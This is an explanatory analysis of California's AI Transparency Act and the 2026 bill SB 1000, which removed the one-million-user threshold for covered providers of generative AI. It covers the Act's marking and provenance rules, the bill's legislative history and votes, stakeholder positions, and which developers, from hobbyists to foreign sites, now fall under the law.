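# SB 1000 and the end of the one-million-user threshold in California's AI Transparency Act

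## What is the AI Transparency Act, and what did SB 1000 change?

The California AI Transparency Act is a consumer-protection law that requires producers of generative AI systems to mark the images, video and audio their systems create. Generative AI is software that creates new text, pictures, sound or video resembling the material its developers trained it on. A viewer may never notice the mark, but software can read it to identify whose system made a picture and when. Producers must also give the public a free tool for reading the marks. SB 942 created the Act (Business and Professions Code, section 22757 and following) in 2024, AB 853 extended it in 2025, and SB 1000 rewrote much of it in 2026.

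A producer with duties under the Act is a "covered provider". Until 30 September 2026, the term covered only producers whose system had more than one million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed this threshold, so anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California is now a covered provider.

### Why lawmakers want AI-made media marked

In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) that realistic fakes threatened to flood social media. Two years later, the committee wrote in its analysis *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) that this had happened. Its examples are mostly deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered recordings of real people. Students at a California middle school shared fake nude images of 16 eighth-graders. A multinational company lost $25.6 million in Hong Kong after a video call on which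 everyone except the victim was fake. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, people spread a forged recording of a candidate who seemed to boast of rigging the vote.

The committee described California's answer as a three-step plan to label AI output "fake", label a good share of real recordings "real", and show the labels where people view content. This is why the law covers camera makers and social networks as well as AI companies. The word "fake" is imprecise, because the mark shows where a file came from, and an honest illustration made with AI carries the same mark as a fraudulent one.

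There are several ways to mark a file, and they fail in different ways.

**A visible label**, which the Act called a "manifest disclosure", is a caption, a logo or a spoken announcement. People can understand it without software, but anyone can crop it out or paste one onto a genuine photograph.

**Metadata** is information attached to a picture or sound file. Ordinary photographs already have some, such as the camera model, the time and often the exact location. The best-known standard for recording origin in metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Its records include a cryptographic signature that identifies who vouches for the information and reveals later tampering. The weakness of metadata is that it stays with the original file, so a screenshot, which creates a new file, doesn't include it.

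**A watermark** is a signal in the pixels or sound that is too faint for a person to notice. It can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which also counted visible logos as watermarks, judged the technology to be in its infancy and wrote that screenshots, compression and editing software remove watermarks fairly easily. It also described a forgery that needs no technical skill. Someone feeds a real photograph into an AI system, which adds a watermark but otherwise leaves the photograph unchanged, so it passes for an AI-made one.

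The Act's central duty is to include a "latent disclosure", a term broad enough to cover both attached data and watermarks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) defined "latent" as present but not manifest. SB 1000 removed the definitions of "latent" and "manifest" but kept the term "latent disclosure", so readers have to assume the old meaning still applies.

The disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Senator Josh Becker, the Menlo Park Democrat who wrote SB 942 and SB 1000, called this information a "nutrition list" at a news conference, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. Information about a file's origin and editing history is generally called provenance data.

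### From SB 942 to SB 1000

An early version of SB 942 went further than the final law, according to the drafts collected on CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024) page. It covered text as well as pictures and sound, required an unavoidable visible notice on AI-made content, and made providers register with the state's Department of Technology, which could charge them a fee and would list them in a public registry. The legislature dropped these additional requirements before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 19 September 2024. The final law required providers to offer a free detection tool and an optional visible label, include a latent disclosure, and bind licensees to keep that disclosure working.

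According to the notes in the California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), the codified text, SB 942 took effect on 1 January 2025 but was to become operative, meaning that its requirements would apply, on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, postponed the operative date to 2 August 2026. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, eleven weeks before the original operative date.

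The new date matched the start of the European Union's marking rules. In a press release from Senator Josh Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the European working group on marking and detection credited the Californian law with helping them define and negotiate those rules. The release's title is wrong by a day, since section 22757.6 of the Act sets the date as 2 August.

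AB 853 also brought in three new groups, whose duties start on 1 January of 2027 or 2028:

- **Large online platforms**, from 1 January 2027. These are social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines above a size threshold. They must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it out.
- **GenAI hosting platforms**, also from 1 January 2027. These are sites and applications that offer the source code or weights of generative AI systems for download by Californians. (Weights are the trained parameters that make a model work.) They must not knowingly make available a system that fails to place the required disclosures.
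- **Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders**, for devices first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028. Those devices must embed latent disclosures by default.

SB 1000 did not change the sections that contain these duties and dates. The Governor of California's signing announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), also lists a separate protection against deleting digital watermarks.

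Becker introduced SB 1000 on 9 February 2026 to fix the Act before August. The bill carried an urgency clause, which lets a California statute take effect on signature instead of the following January but requires a two-thirds vote in each house. It had ample support but was not finished in time. The votes were 33 to 1 in the Senate in May and 72 to 0 in the Assembly on 25 August, according to the legislative history reproduced by CalMatters (2026). Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, as Chapter 861 of the Statutes of 2026, and it took effect that day. By then the Act had been in effect in its older form, with the threshold, for 59 days.

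A good deal of analysis of SB 1000 describes the 9 June draft and may not match the enacted law, because the legislature amended the bill heavily on 21 August. For instance, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June that the bill no longer changed the exemption for games, television and film, but the enacted version does change it. The legislature also finalized the rules on licensees and on technology for disabled people in August.

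### The old and new definitions

SB 1000 removed the user threshold by deleting eight words from the definition. Read from top to bottom, the columns give the full older definition from SB 942 and the full current one from the chaptered text of SB 1000.

| Part of the definition | Until 29 September 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "a person that creates, codes, or otherwise produces | "a person that creates, codes, or otherwise produces |
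| What | a generative artificial intelligence system that | a generative artificial intelligence system that |
| How large | **has over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and** | *(deleted)* |
| Where | is publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state" | is publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state" |

SB 1000 did not change the definition of a generative AI system, which includes systems that produce text. But the marking duty still applies only to images, video, audio and combinations of them, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* pointed out about the earlier version. The provider of a text-only chatbot therefore has no output to mark, even though the chatbot meets the definition.

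The eight words were harder to apply than they look, partly because they didn't specify where the million users had to be. The reference to the state's boundaries describes where the system is accessible, so the natural reading counts users anywhere in the world. By contrast, California's law on automated online accounts, quoted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940*, specifies the country, with a threshold of ten million "unique monthly United States visitors or users".

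It was also unclear whether "monthly" referred to the latest month, any single month or an average. An early draft of SB 942, preserved in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, specified an average over the preceding 12 months, but a later redline on LegiPlex shows those words struck out and not replaced. The final text therefore did not establish whether the law covered a service that had a surge of users in one month and then lost them.

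The threshold did not require *unique* visitors, so one person returning daily might have counted many times. It also did not specify whose users counted when a model ran inside other companies' products. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, may be unable to count users at all because the copies run on other people's machines.

These puzzles now matter, if at all, only for a provider's conduct between 2 August and 29 September 2026.

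### SB 1000's other changes

SB 1000 touched most of the Act's provisions on providers. The main changes, checked against the chaptered text and against Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary from the day after signing, are these:

| Subject | Before SB 1000 | Since SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tool | "AI detection tool" | "Disclosure verification tool"; a qualifying third party's tool will do |
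| Visible label | Provider must offer users the option | No such duty |
| Trivial edits | No exception | "Minor modifications", such as cropping or resizing, do not count |
| Licensees | Contract clause; revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering a breach | Notice of duties; terminate access or send a notice to comply within 72 hours |
| Media exemption | Games, television, streaming, film and "interactive experiences" not generated by users | Video games not generated by users |
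| Assistive technology | Covered like any other system | Outside the Act until 1 January 2029 |

The tool's new name is more accurate, because the Act has only ever required a tool that recognises the output of the provider's own system. The old name, "AI detection tool", suggests software that can judge whether any picture was made by AI.

SB 942 required a latent disclosure in content that the provider's system created. SB 1000 extends this requirement to content the system altered, except for minor modifications, and the disclosure must indicate whether the system created or altered the content. For example, an AI editor now has to mark a real photograph if it replaces the background, but not if it only sharpens the image.

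Dropping the visible label was the change that drew a serious objection. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) attributes the removal to a concern that such labels are easy to spoof and could confuse people. The bill's author added that once some pictures carry labels, viewers may assume the rest are authentic. ForensicVB LLC, which supported the bill, said offenders reportedly label real images of child abuse "AI-generated" in the hope that investigators will look elsewhere.

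The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which otherwise welcomed the bill, replied that a visible label is still the most accessible way for consumers to tell where content came from, and that its usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading people in the vast majority of cases. It has a point, since a latent disclosure helps only people who have a tool and a reason to use it, or who see the picture on a platform that displays the information. But SB 942 required providers only to offer users the option of a visible label, and someone making a picture to deceive people would probably not have chosen it. Providers can still offer labels voluntarily.

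The deferral for assistive technology responds to a complaint from Disability Rights California. People with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy may speak through AI voice tools, and marking that speech as synthetic would misrepresent their own words and might reveal a disability. The bill's author feared that bad actors would exploit a permanent exemption. The enacted compromise exempts these systems until 2029. After that, every latent disclosure must indicate whether the system is designed primarily as assistive technology.

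SB 1000 also brought the rules for providers' marks closer to the rules for what platforms must detect. AB 853 requires platforms to detect provenance data only if it complies with widely adopted specifications from an established standards-setting body. SB 942 held providers to a vaguer test, consistency with "widely accepted industry standards", which did not guarantee that their marks would be in formats platforms had to detect. Becker argued that some marks might therefore go unread, but overstated the gap by saying that SB 942 had put no matching requirement on providers. SB 1000 now defines provenance data by reference to specifications from a standards-setting body, and requires latent disclosures to comply or interoperate with "widely recognized industry standards". The two phrases still differ, but a provider that follows an established standard such as C2PA's has a good case that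 it meets both.

SB 1000 kept one size threshold, the one for large online platforms. A social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or search engine counts as a large online platform only if it exceeded 2,000,000 unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months. As a result, from January 2027 a picture from an image generator with fifty users must carry a latent disclosure, but a forum with a million users does not have to check for one.

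## Why did the legislature remove the threshold?

The legislature gave two short explanations, both in Senate documents. Senate staff wrote that the change would reach people who download and modify open-source AI systems. It does reach those who publish their modified systems, but not those who keep them private. Senator Becker argued that marking content is cheap compared with developing a model, but that isn't true for many of the small developers the Act now covers.

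### Reaching people who modify open models

The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in April that removing the threshold would make disclosure duties "fall on those who download and modify open-source systems". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses repeated the sentence in *SB 1000* (2026), its analysis for the Senate's vote in May.

The old definition did leave a gap. The developer of an open-weight model can build in a marking function, but anyone who downloads the model can delete that function and offer the modified model on a new website. Under that definition, the website's owner did not become a covered provider until the site passed a million monthly users. The owner might have had a contractual duty to keep the marking function working, but only if the original developer was large enough to be covered.

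The clearest example in the record is "nudification", the use of AI to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that people had exploited open-source models for this purpose, and that easy-to-use websites and phone apps had proliferated as a result. It put visits to nudification sites at over 200 million in the first half of 2024. That is about 33 million a month, so the busiest sites may already have exceeded the old threshold. Now anyone who produces such a system and makes it available to Californians is a covered provider, however few users it has. This gives prosecutors a simpler case against the smaller sites, because they can show that a site's pictures lack the required marks without proving that any particular picture is illegal.

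The Act probably doesn't cover someone who modifies a model and publishes only its output. A covered provider has to produce a system that is "publicly accessible" in California, and a copy running on one person's computer is not, even if that person posts its output online. This is a serious limit, since someone committing fraud or forging a candidate's voice needs only one working copy and has no reason to share it.

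The licensing rules can reach such people indirectly. Under the chaptered text reproduced by CalMatters, a licensee who receives a notice of noncompliance must fix the system or stop "using or making available" it, and "using" seems to include private use. But the original provider has to know about the modification and be able to identify who made it, and the Act does not require providers to investigate. Someone who downloads a model anonymously and tells nobody is unlikely to get a notice.

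The change also goes well beyond its stated purpose, because it covers a startup that trained its own small model and never modified anyone else's. The legislature could have kept the threshold and added a duty for anyone who publishes a modified version of a system that marks its output. The Senate analyses do not discuss that option.

### The cost comparison

In a statement quoted by the Senate committee, Becker justified removing the threshold by the low cost of implementing current provenance standards "relative to costs of model development". This is reasonable for a company that has trained a large model from scratch, since marking the output takes little work compared with the training.

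Many small providers only fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, perhaps so that it draws in a particular style. To use invented figures, a $5,000 setup cost for marking would be 0.05% of the cost of a $10 million training run but ten times the cost of a $500 fine-tune. The extra cost could be small if the fine-tuner inherits a working marking function from the original developer, but Becker's comparison would not be the reason.

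Becker referred to the cost of provenance standards, so the comparison also leaves out the verification tool that the bill requires providers to arrange, even if it is a third party's.

A more basic problem, which applies to large companies too, is that the price of training a model is a poor guide to what a duty costs or how much good it does. Whether the duty is worthwhile depends on both.

Becker may have had a third reason, which was to match European Union law. His statement also says the bill brings the Act into line with "international provenance disclosure regimes", and at a June hearing he mentioned the EU's code of practice for Article 50 of its AI Act. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content however many users they have, so matching it would be a natural reason to drop California's threshold, though Becker did not explicitly make that connection.

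### How little the legislature debated it

The Assembly's analyses give neither of the two reasons, so members who relied on them could not learn from them why Becker wanted the change. In June, the Assembly committee's analysis listed the change among "various minor adjustments", next to the new name for the detection tool, and four pages later put it first in a list of "major changes". The analysis's version of Becker's statement omits the sentence about costs.

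The hearing on 16 June provided little more information. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), shows that Becker presented the bill without mentioning the threshold. A lobbyist for Google and Adobe spoke in support, nobody spoke against it, and no member asked a question.

Members did discuss the burden of regulation that day, but in connection with SB 1050, which would require advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. Assemblymember Carl DeMaio objected that "there is a cost of regulation" and said he knew many people working with AI who could not keep track of every law. He voted against SB 1050 but then voted for SB 1000, which extends legal duties to many people of the kind he described.

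The fiscal analyses estimated only the state's costs. The Senate Committee on Appropriations wrote that covering more providers might lead to more lawsuits, but could not say how many. It put staff costs at about $10,500 for each eight-hour court day. The Department of Justice expected no significant cost, and the Department of Technology noted that it would not be a covered provider. The Assembly's appropriations committee later added "potential minor costs" for enforcement by the Department of Justice.

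Appropriations committees normally look only at public money. But the policy committees did not estimate private costs either, and none of the Senate or Assembly analyses includes a count of the developers who would become covered providers. Legislators therefore had no basis for estimating the total burden.

In one developer's view, press coverage didn't fill the gap. The August blog post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* complained that most reports treated SB 1000 as a deepfake-labelling bill and missed its importance for people who work on open models. It also warned that the urgency clause would leave them no time to prepare.

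The bill passed every vote easily:

| Date in 2026 | Vote | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Senate privacy committee | 8 | 1 (Jones) |
| 14 May | Senate appropriations committee | 5 | 0 |
| 19 May | Full Senate | 33 | 1 (Choi) |
| 16 June | Assembly privacy committee | 15 | 0 |
| 1 July | Assembly appropriations committee | 10 | 0 |
| 25 August | Full Assembly | 72 | 0 |
| 27 August | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's amendments | 40 (first logged as 39) | 0 |

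These vote totals are little help in judging support for removing the threshold, because legislators voted on the whole bill. SB 1000 also fixed problems that worried industry and consumer groups, so a member who disliked one provision had good reason to accept it for the sake of the rest. The nearest thing to a contested vote in the Assembly was a 55 to 17 vote to suspend one of its own rules on 21 August, the day it amended the bill.

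### Who took a position

The Assembly committee's June analysis quotes letters about the bill from four organisations. Two praised the removal of the threshold, and the passages quoted from the other two do not mention it.

| Organisation | Position in June | On the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | Support | Named its removal as part of "an appropriate expansion" of the Act |
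| California Initiative for Technology and Democracy | Support if amended | Welcomed making all creators of generative AI systems responsible for disclosures |
| Transparency Coalition.ai | Support | No comment quoted; wanted clear information about where content comes from |
| TechNet, a technology trade association | Support if amended | No comment quoted; wanted an exemption for business-to-business uses and less responsibility for policing licensees |

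Large technology companies did not defend the threshold, and they had little reason to. It had never protected them, and removing it put their smaller competitors under the same rules. The threshold mostly protected small developers and hobbyists, who seldom have lobbyists. Many of them may not have known that the bill affected them.

The closest thing they had to representatives was a coalition of GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and models, Firefox maker Mozilla, and image-generator developer Black Forest Labs. In June GitHub announced that the coalition was seeking "targeted amendments". The coalition objected that the bill made providers revoke licences, while open-source licences are meant to be irrevocable. GitHub called this issue, which is separate from the threshold, "narrow but important".

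Yet the official analyses record no opposition, from the first in April to the last in August. There are several likely explanations.

One possible reason the coalition is missing from the Senate's August floor analysis is the way the legislature sorts positions. The analysis has headings only for support and opposition, which leaves no obvious place for a group that asked for amendments but did not call for the bill's defeat. TechNet and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy are also missing, although both were in the June analysis.

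Timing also mattered. The Senate committee wrote in April that it had received no "timely" opposition, which excludes any that arrived late. Letters for one hearing, listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *April 1, 2025 Bill Hearing* (2025), were due a week in advance. The Assembly privacy committee required witnesses to submit their positions before its hearing on 16 June. GitHub published its announcement on 23 June, when the bill had only a fiscal committee and the floor votes ahead of it.

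The lists are also incomplete. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation that works with video, wrote to Becker on 17 August to support the bill subject to an amendment. The list that Senate staff verified eight days later omits WITNESS, as well as Google and Adobe, whose lobbyist had spoken publicly for the bill. WITNESS's letter mentions the coalition's letter, so people following the bill knew about the complaint.

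Some people saw the coalition as opponents regardless of what the official lists showed. In July, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, published a template letter for people to send to their senators, accusing the companies of deliberately misunderstanding open-source licences "in an effort to oppose legislation".

The legislature does seem to have listened. The August amendments let a provider send a notice to comply instead of ending the licence, which the Assembly's floor analysis explains as "accounting for common digital licensing practices". So "none received" means that no organisation was officially recorded as an opponent. It is weak evidence that everyone was content with the bill, and even weaker evidence that anyone had examined the threshold.

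### Was there a good case for keeping a threshold?

The best argument for a threshold is that some compliance costs are fixed. A developer has to learn the law, add the marks and arrange a verification tool whether the system has fifty users or fifty million. If this work cost a hypothetical $5,000, a service with a million users would pay half a cent per user, while a service with fifty would pay $100 per user. A small project might block Californians or shut down.

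With a threshold, the state could also exempt most developers and still have most AI-generated pictures marked, if a few large services make most of them. This is plausible, because a few companies tend to dominate online services, but the analyses contain no figures on the large services' share of the pictures.

Counting pictures is misleading, though, because the harm a picture does has little to do with how popular the system that made it is. Most AI-generated pictures are harmless, but people who want to deceive others have a reason to use a system that doesn't leave marks, and the old rule allowed small services to offer one. A threshold may therefore exempt a small share of all content but a larger share of the content that lawmakers worry about. Removing the threshold closes only one option for people who want to deceive, since they can still run a private copy of a system or use a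 foreign service that ignores California law.

Wider coverage also makes the marks more informative. If only large services mark their output, an unmarked picture could easily come from a small AI system. As more systems comply, a missing mark becomes somewhat better evidence that a picture is real. It will never be strong evidence, because people can remove marks and private systems don't have to add them. Once platforms start to display hidden marks, people may also trust unmarked pictures too readily, which was Becker's own objection to visible labels.

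A universal rule also avoids the difficult question of how to count users, and developers can build marking into a product from the start instead of adding it in a hurry when the product becomes popular.

On balance, there is a good case for covering small public services that produce realistic images, video or voices. The Act now treats a hobbyist whose model draws only cartoon cats the same way, though the case for covering the hobbyist is much weaker.

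The legislature could have treated small providers more gently by giving them time to adapt, as it did for assistive technology, or by basing an exemption on what a system can produce. The March draft of SB 1000 applied such a test to video games, exempting only those that could not make images or video "that a reasonable person could confuse with reality". Becker dropped that wording in June after negotiations with industry and the Assembly committee, and the enacted Act has no equivalent for small providers.

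## Which developers are newly covered?

Most of the developers that SB 1000 newly covers offer public image, video or voice systems with fewer than a million monthly users. They range from funded startups to individuals who post a modified model online. SB 1000 also covers a smaller group of entertainment and interactive services by deleting their separate exemption.

Without the user threshold, coverage depends on the rest of the definition. Most of the hard cases involve people who build on someone else's model.

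### A "person" of any size

The Act does not define "person", which in law normally includes companies and other organisations as well as individuals. The definition of a covered provider does not exclude volunteers, students or charities. Nor does it mention money, so it applies equally to developers who give a model away and those who sell access.

The definition is harder to apply to group projects. It includes a person who "codes" a system, and someone who contributes ten lines to a volunteer-run image generator has helped to code it. But the chaptered text, as CalMatters reproduces it, requires each mark to convey "the name of the covered provider" along with the name of the system. This suggests that legislators meant whoever is responsible for the system as a whole, such as the company or project that releases it. On that reading, neither an occasional contributor nor an employee is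 a covered provider. If a project has no legal entity, the responsible person may be the maintainer who publishes the releases.

The Act doesn't mention public bodies, so it is unclear whether a state university is a "person". A private university clearly is.

### Producing a system

A covered provider "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system. All three verbs describe making something. The Act uses "making available" in its provisions on hosting platforms and licensees, but not in this definition. This suggests that someone who only passes on an exact copy of another developer's model is not a covered provider. A site that offers the copy for download would fall under the rules on hosting platforms instead.

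Senate staff expected the change to reach people who modify open-source systems, which makes sense only if modifying a system can count as producing one. Fine-tuning alters a model's weights, so the result is a different system. The blog post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* reached the same conclusion about the June draft, which had the same definition. Its example of a covered provider is a developer who posts a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight image model, that someone in Sacramento can download.

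The Act makes it difficult for a hobbyist to argue that weights are only a file of numbers, and not a "system" without software to run them. Its rule for hosting platforms applies even to a site that offers only weights, and it calls what the site makes available a "GenAI system". That wording would make little sense if publishing the weights did not count as publishing the system.

#### Small add-on files

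Many hobbyists publish a small file instead of a whole modified model. The file, often called a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), adjusts an existing model when a user loads the two together. It might make the model draw in watercolour or depict one particular character.

The Act's text doesn't settle whether publishing an add-on file makes someone a covered provider. The Act defines a generative AI system as an AI that "can generate" content, and an add-on file can't generate anything alone, which is a good argument for leaving such files out. But the file consists of weights, which its author made to change how an existing model behaves. A person who merged the file into the model and published the result would almost certainly be a covered provider, so it would be odd if publishing the same change separately avoided the Act altogether.

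#### Apps built on another company's model

It is also unclear whether the law covers developers of apps that send a user's request to another company's model and display the result, as many small AI products do. The same is true for websites that run an unmodified open-weight model behind a new interface.

There is a reasonable case that developers who build apps on other companies' AI models are covered providers. The Act regulates systems rather than models, and an app with its own interface, instructions and filters is arguably a system that its developer coded. The camera rules strengthen this argument because they exclude anyone "exclusively engaged in the assembly of a capture device" from the definition of a camera maker, while the Act has no such exclusion for those who assemble AI products from other companies' parts.

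The opposing argument starts from the definition of a generative AI system, whose output must resemble "the system's training data". An app without its own model has no training data, so the phrase seems to describe the model. The Act also has separate rules for licensees, which would be less necessary if every licensee with a public product were already a covered provider.

The second reading fits better when the developer adds only an interface. It gets weaker as the developer does more, such as fine-tuning the supplier's model or combining several models to turn a script into a finished video.

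Whether an app's developer is covered matters most when the app loses the marks on AI-generated pictures. A supplier that complies with the Act includes a latent disclosure in its pictures, but an app that compresses or converts them can unintentionally destroy attached metadata. WITNESS, the human-rights organisation, wrote in August that provenance information already disappears in this way, when licensees strip it out or an intermediary with no duty to preserve it reprocesses the file. If the app's developer is not a covered provider, the Act may offer no remedy, because its rules on licensees deal with changes to the licensed system, and an app can damage the files without changing that system.

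### What counts as generative AI

The Act defines a generative AI system as an AI that can generate "derived synthetic content", including text, images, video and audio, that resembles its training data. Software that follows fixed rules and was not trained on data, such as an ordinary colour filter or a game's random map generator, therefore falls outside the definition.

The act also doesn't cover AI that only predicts or sorts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted Netflix, whose software predicts what a viewer will like, with ChatGPT, which writes new paragraphs.

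Photo restoration tools are a borderline case. An AI enlarger trained on real photographs adds plausible detail that was not in the original, so it seems to generate synthetic content. But the Act lists scaling, sharpening and noise removal among the minor modifications that need no mark, so the developer of a tool that does only these things may be a covered provider with nothing to mark. If the tool also fills in the missing half of a face, the developer has to mark the result.

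#### Text systems

A text-only chatbot meets the definition but has no output to mark, because the marking requirement depends on the kind of output, whatever the product is called. If a chatbot reads its answers aloud in a synthetic voice, its provider has to mark the audio where technically feasible. It is less clear whether a provider has to mark a chart drawn by code the chatbot wrote, since the system produced text but the user sees a picture.

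Some of the Act's duties don't depend on the kind of content a system makes, so they could still affect a covered provider's text-only service. Read literally, the Act requires the provider of a text-only chatbot to offer a tool for checking whether the chatbot made a picture, even though it can't make pictures. A court would probably find this requirement pointless and decline to enforce it.

The privacy rule in section 22757.2(d) is more troublesome. It bars a covered provider from making access to its system depend on personal information beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". The Act doesn't require users to identify themselves, so on a literal reading a provider could not require an email address to sign up for a chatbot. It also could not require card details from paying customers, which legislators can hardly have intended.

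The rule expressly mentions the generative AI system as well as the verification tool, although its placement in a section about the tool supports a narrower reading. Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule is equally broad.

### Publicly accessible in California

The definition depends on access to the system, regardless of whether anyone has used it. A new video generator with no users can make its developer a covered provider. A developer that never advertises or sells to Californians still has a publicly accessible system if Californians can open its site. A camera maker, by contrast, has duties only if it produces devices "for sale in the state".

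The same words cover developers based abroad, because they refer to where the public can access the system, not where the developer is based. Whether California can enforce the Act against them is a separate question. A developer who blocks visitors from California has a good argument that the system isn't accessible there, even if a few people get around the block.

Charging a fee or requiring an account probably doesn't make a system private, since anyone willing to pay or register can use it. Invite-only systems are less clear. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee quoted an article about Sora 2, an OpenAI video app that passed a million downloads in five days while still invite-only. It would be strange to call that app private. A test among twenty friends is easier to call private, but the Act doesn't define the boundary.

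Two consequences of the wording may surprise people who published a model and moved on:

- **Old releases count.** The Act applies to a system that "is" publicly accessible, with no exception for one released before the law existed. The legislature did write a starting point for cameras, whose makers have duties only for devices first produced for sale from 2028. A student who posted an image model in 2023 and left it online is therefore a covered provider now.
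- **Other people's copies may count.** The definition doesn't require the producer to be the one who provides access. Suppose the student deletes the model but strangers keep copies on other sites. The student still produced it, and the public can still reach it. The same reasoning would apply to a company whose private model leaked. A court might well refuse to hold someone responsible for access that they ended or never allowed, but it would have to read a limit into the text.

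A model that anyone can download and alter may not be able to carry a durable mark. That would affect its developer's compliance with the Act but not whether the developer is a covered provider.

### The two exemptions

Section 22757.5 now contains two exemptions, one for video games and a temporary one for assistive technology. The Act has no exemption for small businesses, nonprofits, research, teaching or open-source software.

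WITNESS played down the effect on open-source developers. In its August letter, it endorsed the Software Freedom Conservancy's view that none of the generative AI systems the bill would reach are open source today. This presumably relies on a strict definition of open source, which many freely downloadable models fail because their developers restrict how people may use them or withhold the training data. Even so, the claim is hard to defend for a law without a size threshold, because a single small image model released with its code, weights and training data under a free licence would disprove it. The definition of a covered provider also doesn't depend on the licence, so releasing a system as open source wouldn't exempt its developer.

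#### Video games

The first exemption applies to any product, service, website or application that provides "exclusively non-user-generated videogames". The Act does not define this phrase or any of its parts. It ordinarily means games made by studios rather than players.

A studio game whose characters speak in AI-generated voices is therefore exempt, but a platform where players build and share their own games is not. The exemption is less clear for a studio game that generates a picture of a monster from a player's description, because the player arguably created the monster even though the studio made the game.

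"Exclusively" could matter as much as "non-user-generated". An app that offers both studio games and a tool for making profile pictures does not exclusively provide games, so it seems to lose the exemption entirely.

The exemption doesn't depend on how realistic the game's pictures are, so developers have an incentive to add a score and a few levels to a face-swapping tool and call it a game. A court would probably disregard the label, but it would find little guidance in the text.

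#### Film, television, streaming and interactive services

Until SB 1000, the same exemption also covered services that provided exclusively non-user-generated television, streaming, films or "interactive experiences". The Assembly privacy committee's June analysis attributed the old wording to concerns from the video game industry, which may be why the August amendment kept the exemption only for games. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy had complained that "interactive experiences" was undefined, and it welcomed an earlier draft that removed the phrase.

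Losing the exemption does not make every studio and broadcaster a covered provider. When a studio uses AI for special effects, the audience sees the finished film but cannot use the system that made the effects. The same is true of a streaming service that only carries such films.

The change matters where the audience can make the system generate something. For example:

- a streaming service that creates a spoken summary of the last episode when a viewer asks for one;
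- an interactive drama that generates new scenes to match the viewer's choices;
- a museum app that lets visitors hold a conversation with a talking portrait.

Each developer would be a covered provider if it produced the system itself and the public could use it in California. Some of these services may never have qualified for the old exemption, because a scene that a viewer helped to shape is arguably user-generated. The services that most clearly lost the exemption are those where the company's system creates the material and the audience does little more than press a button. Most of them presumably also had fewer than a million users, so SB 1000 removed both of their protections, the exemption and the user threshold, on the same day.

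#### Assistive technology

Until 1 January 2029, the Act does not apply to a generative AI system "designed to primarily function as assistive technology". Assistive technology includes any item, equipment or product system that people use to increase, maintain or improve the abilities of individuals with disabilities. Disability Rights California had suggested exempting audio tools, but the enacted exemption also covers systems that make images or video.

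The exemption depends on what the developer designed the system to do, not on who uses it. An app built to speak for people who have lost their voices is exempt even when someone without a disability tries it. The provider of a general voice-cloning service, however, must mark speech as synthetic even when the user is a person with ALS who relies on the service for everyday conversation. Disability Rights California wanted to prevent this outcome, but the exemption does so only for people who use specialised products.

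An early version of the bill exempted accessibility products only if their developers had designed them, as far as was technically feasible, to stop people from downloading or storing the output. That condition would have made it harder to circulate unmarked fakes made with an exempt system. It would also have stopped a disabled person from saving a voice message or recording a lecture. The enacted version drops that condition and instead prohibits providers from falsely presenting a system as primarily assistive.

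### How the definition applies to common cases

The table applies the enacted wording to ten kinds of developer. Each answer is an interpretation of the text, and the last column estimates how likely a court is to agree with it.

| Developer | Covered provider? | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with its own image model on a public website | Yes | It produced the model, and Californians can use it | High |
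| App that calls another company's model | Probably not if it adds only an interface | The supplier produced the model, but the app may be a "system" too | Low |
| Voice-cloning service with 5,000 users | Yes, unless designed primarily as assistive technology | User numbers no longer matter, and the output is audio | High |
| Hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned image model | Yes | Changing the weights produces a new system that Californians can download | Fairly high |
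| Hobbyist who publishes a small add-on file | Unclear | The file can't generate anything alone but changes what a model makes | Low |
| University with a demo on an open web page | Yes, though a public university may dispute that it is a "person" | The Act has no exemption for research or teaching | High for private universities, medium for public ones |
| Company selling access to its model only to businesses | Probably, if any business can sign up | The Act has no business-to-business exemption, but "publicly" is open to argument | Medium |
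| Company with an internal tool | No | The public can't use it | High |
| Developer of a text-only chatbot | Yes, but with no output to mark | The definition includes text, and the marking duty does not | High |
| Foreign developer whose site Californians can open | Yes | The definition depends on where people can reach the system | High |

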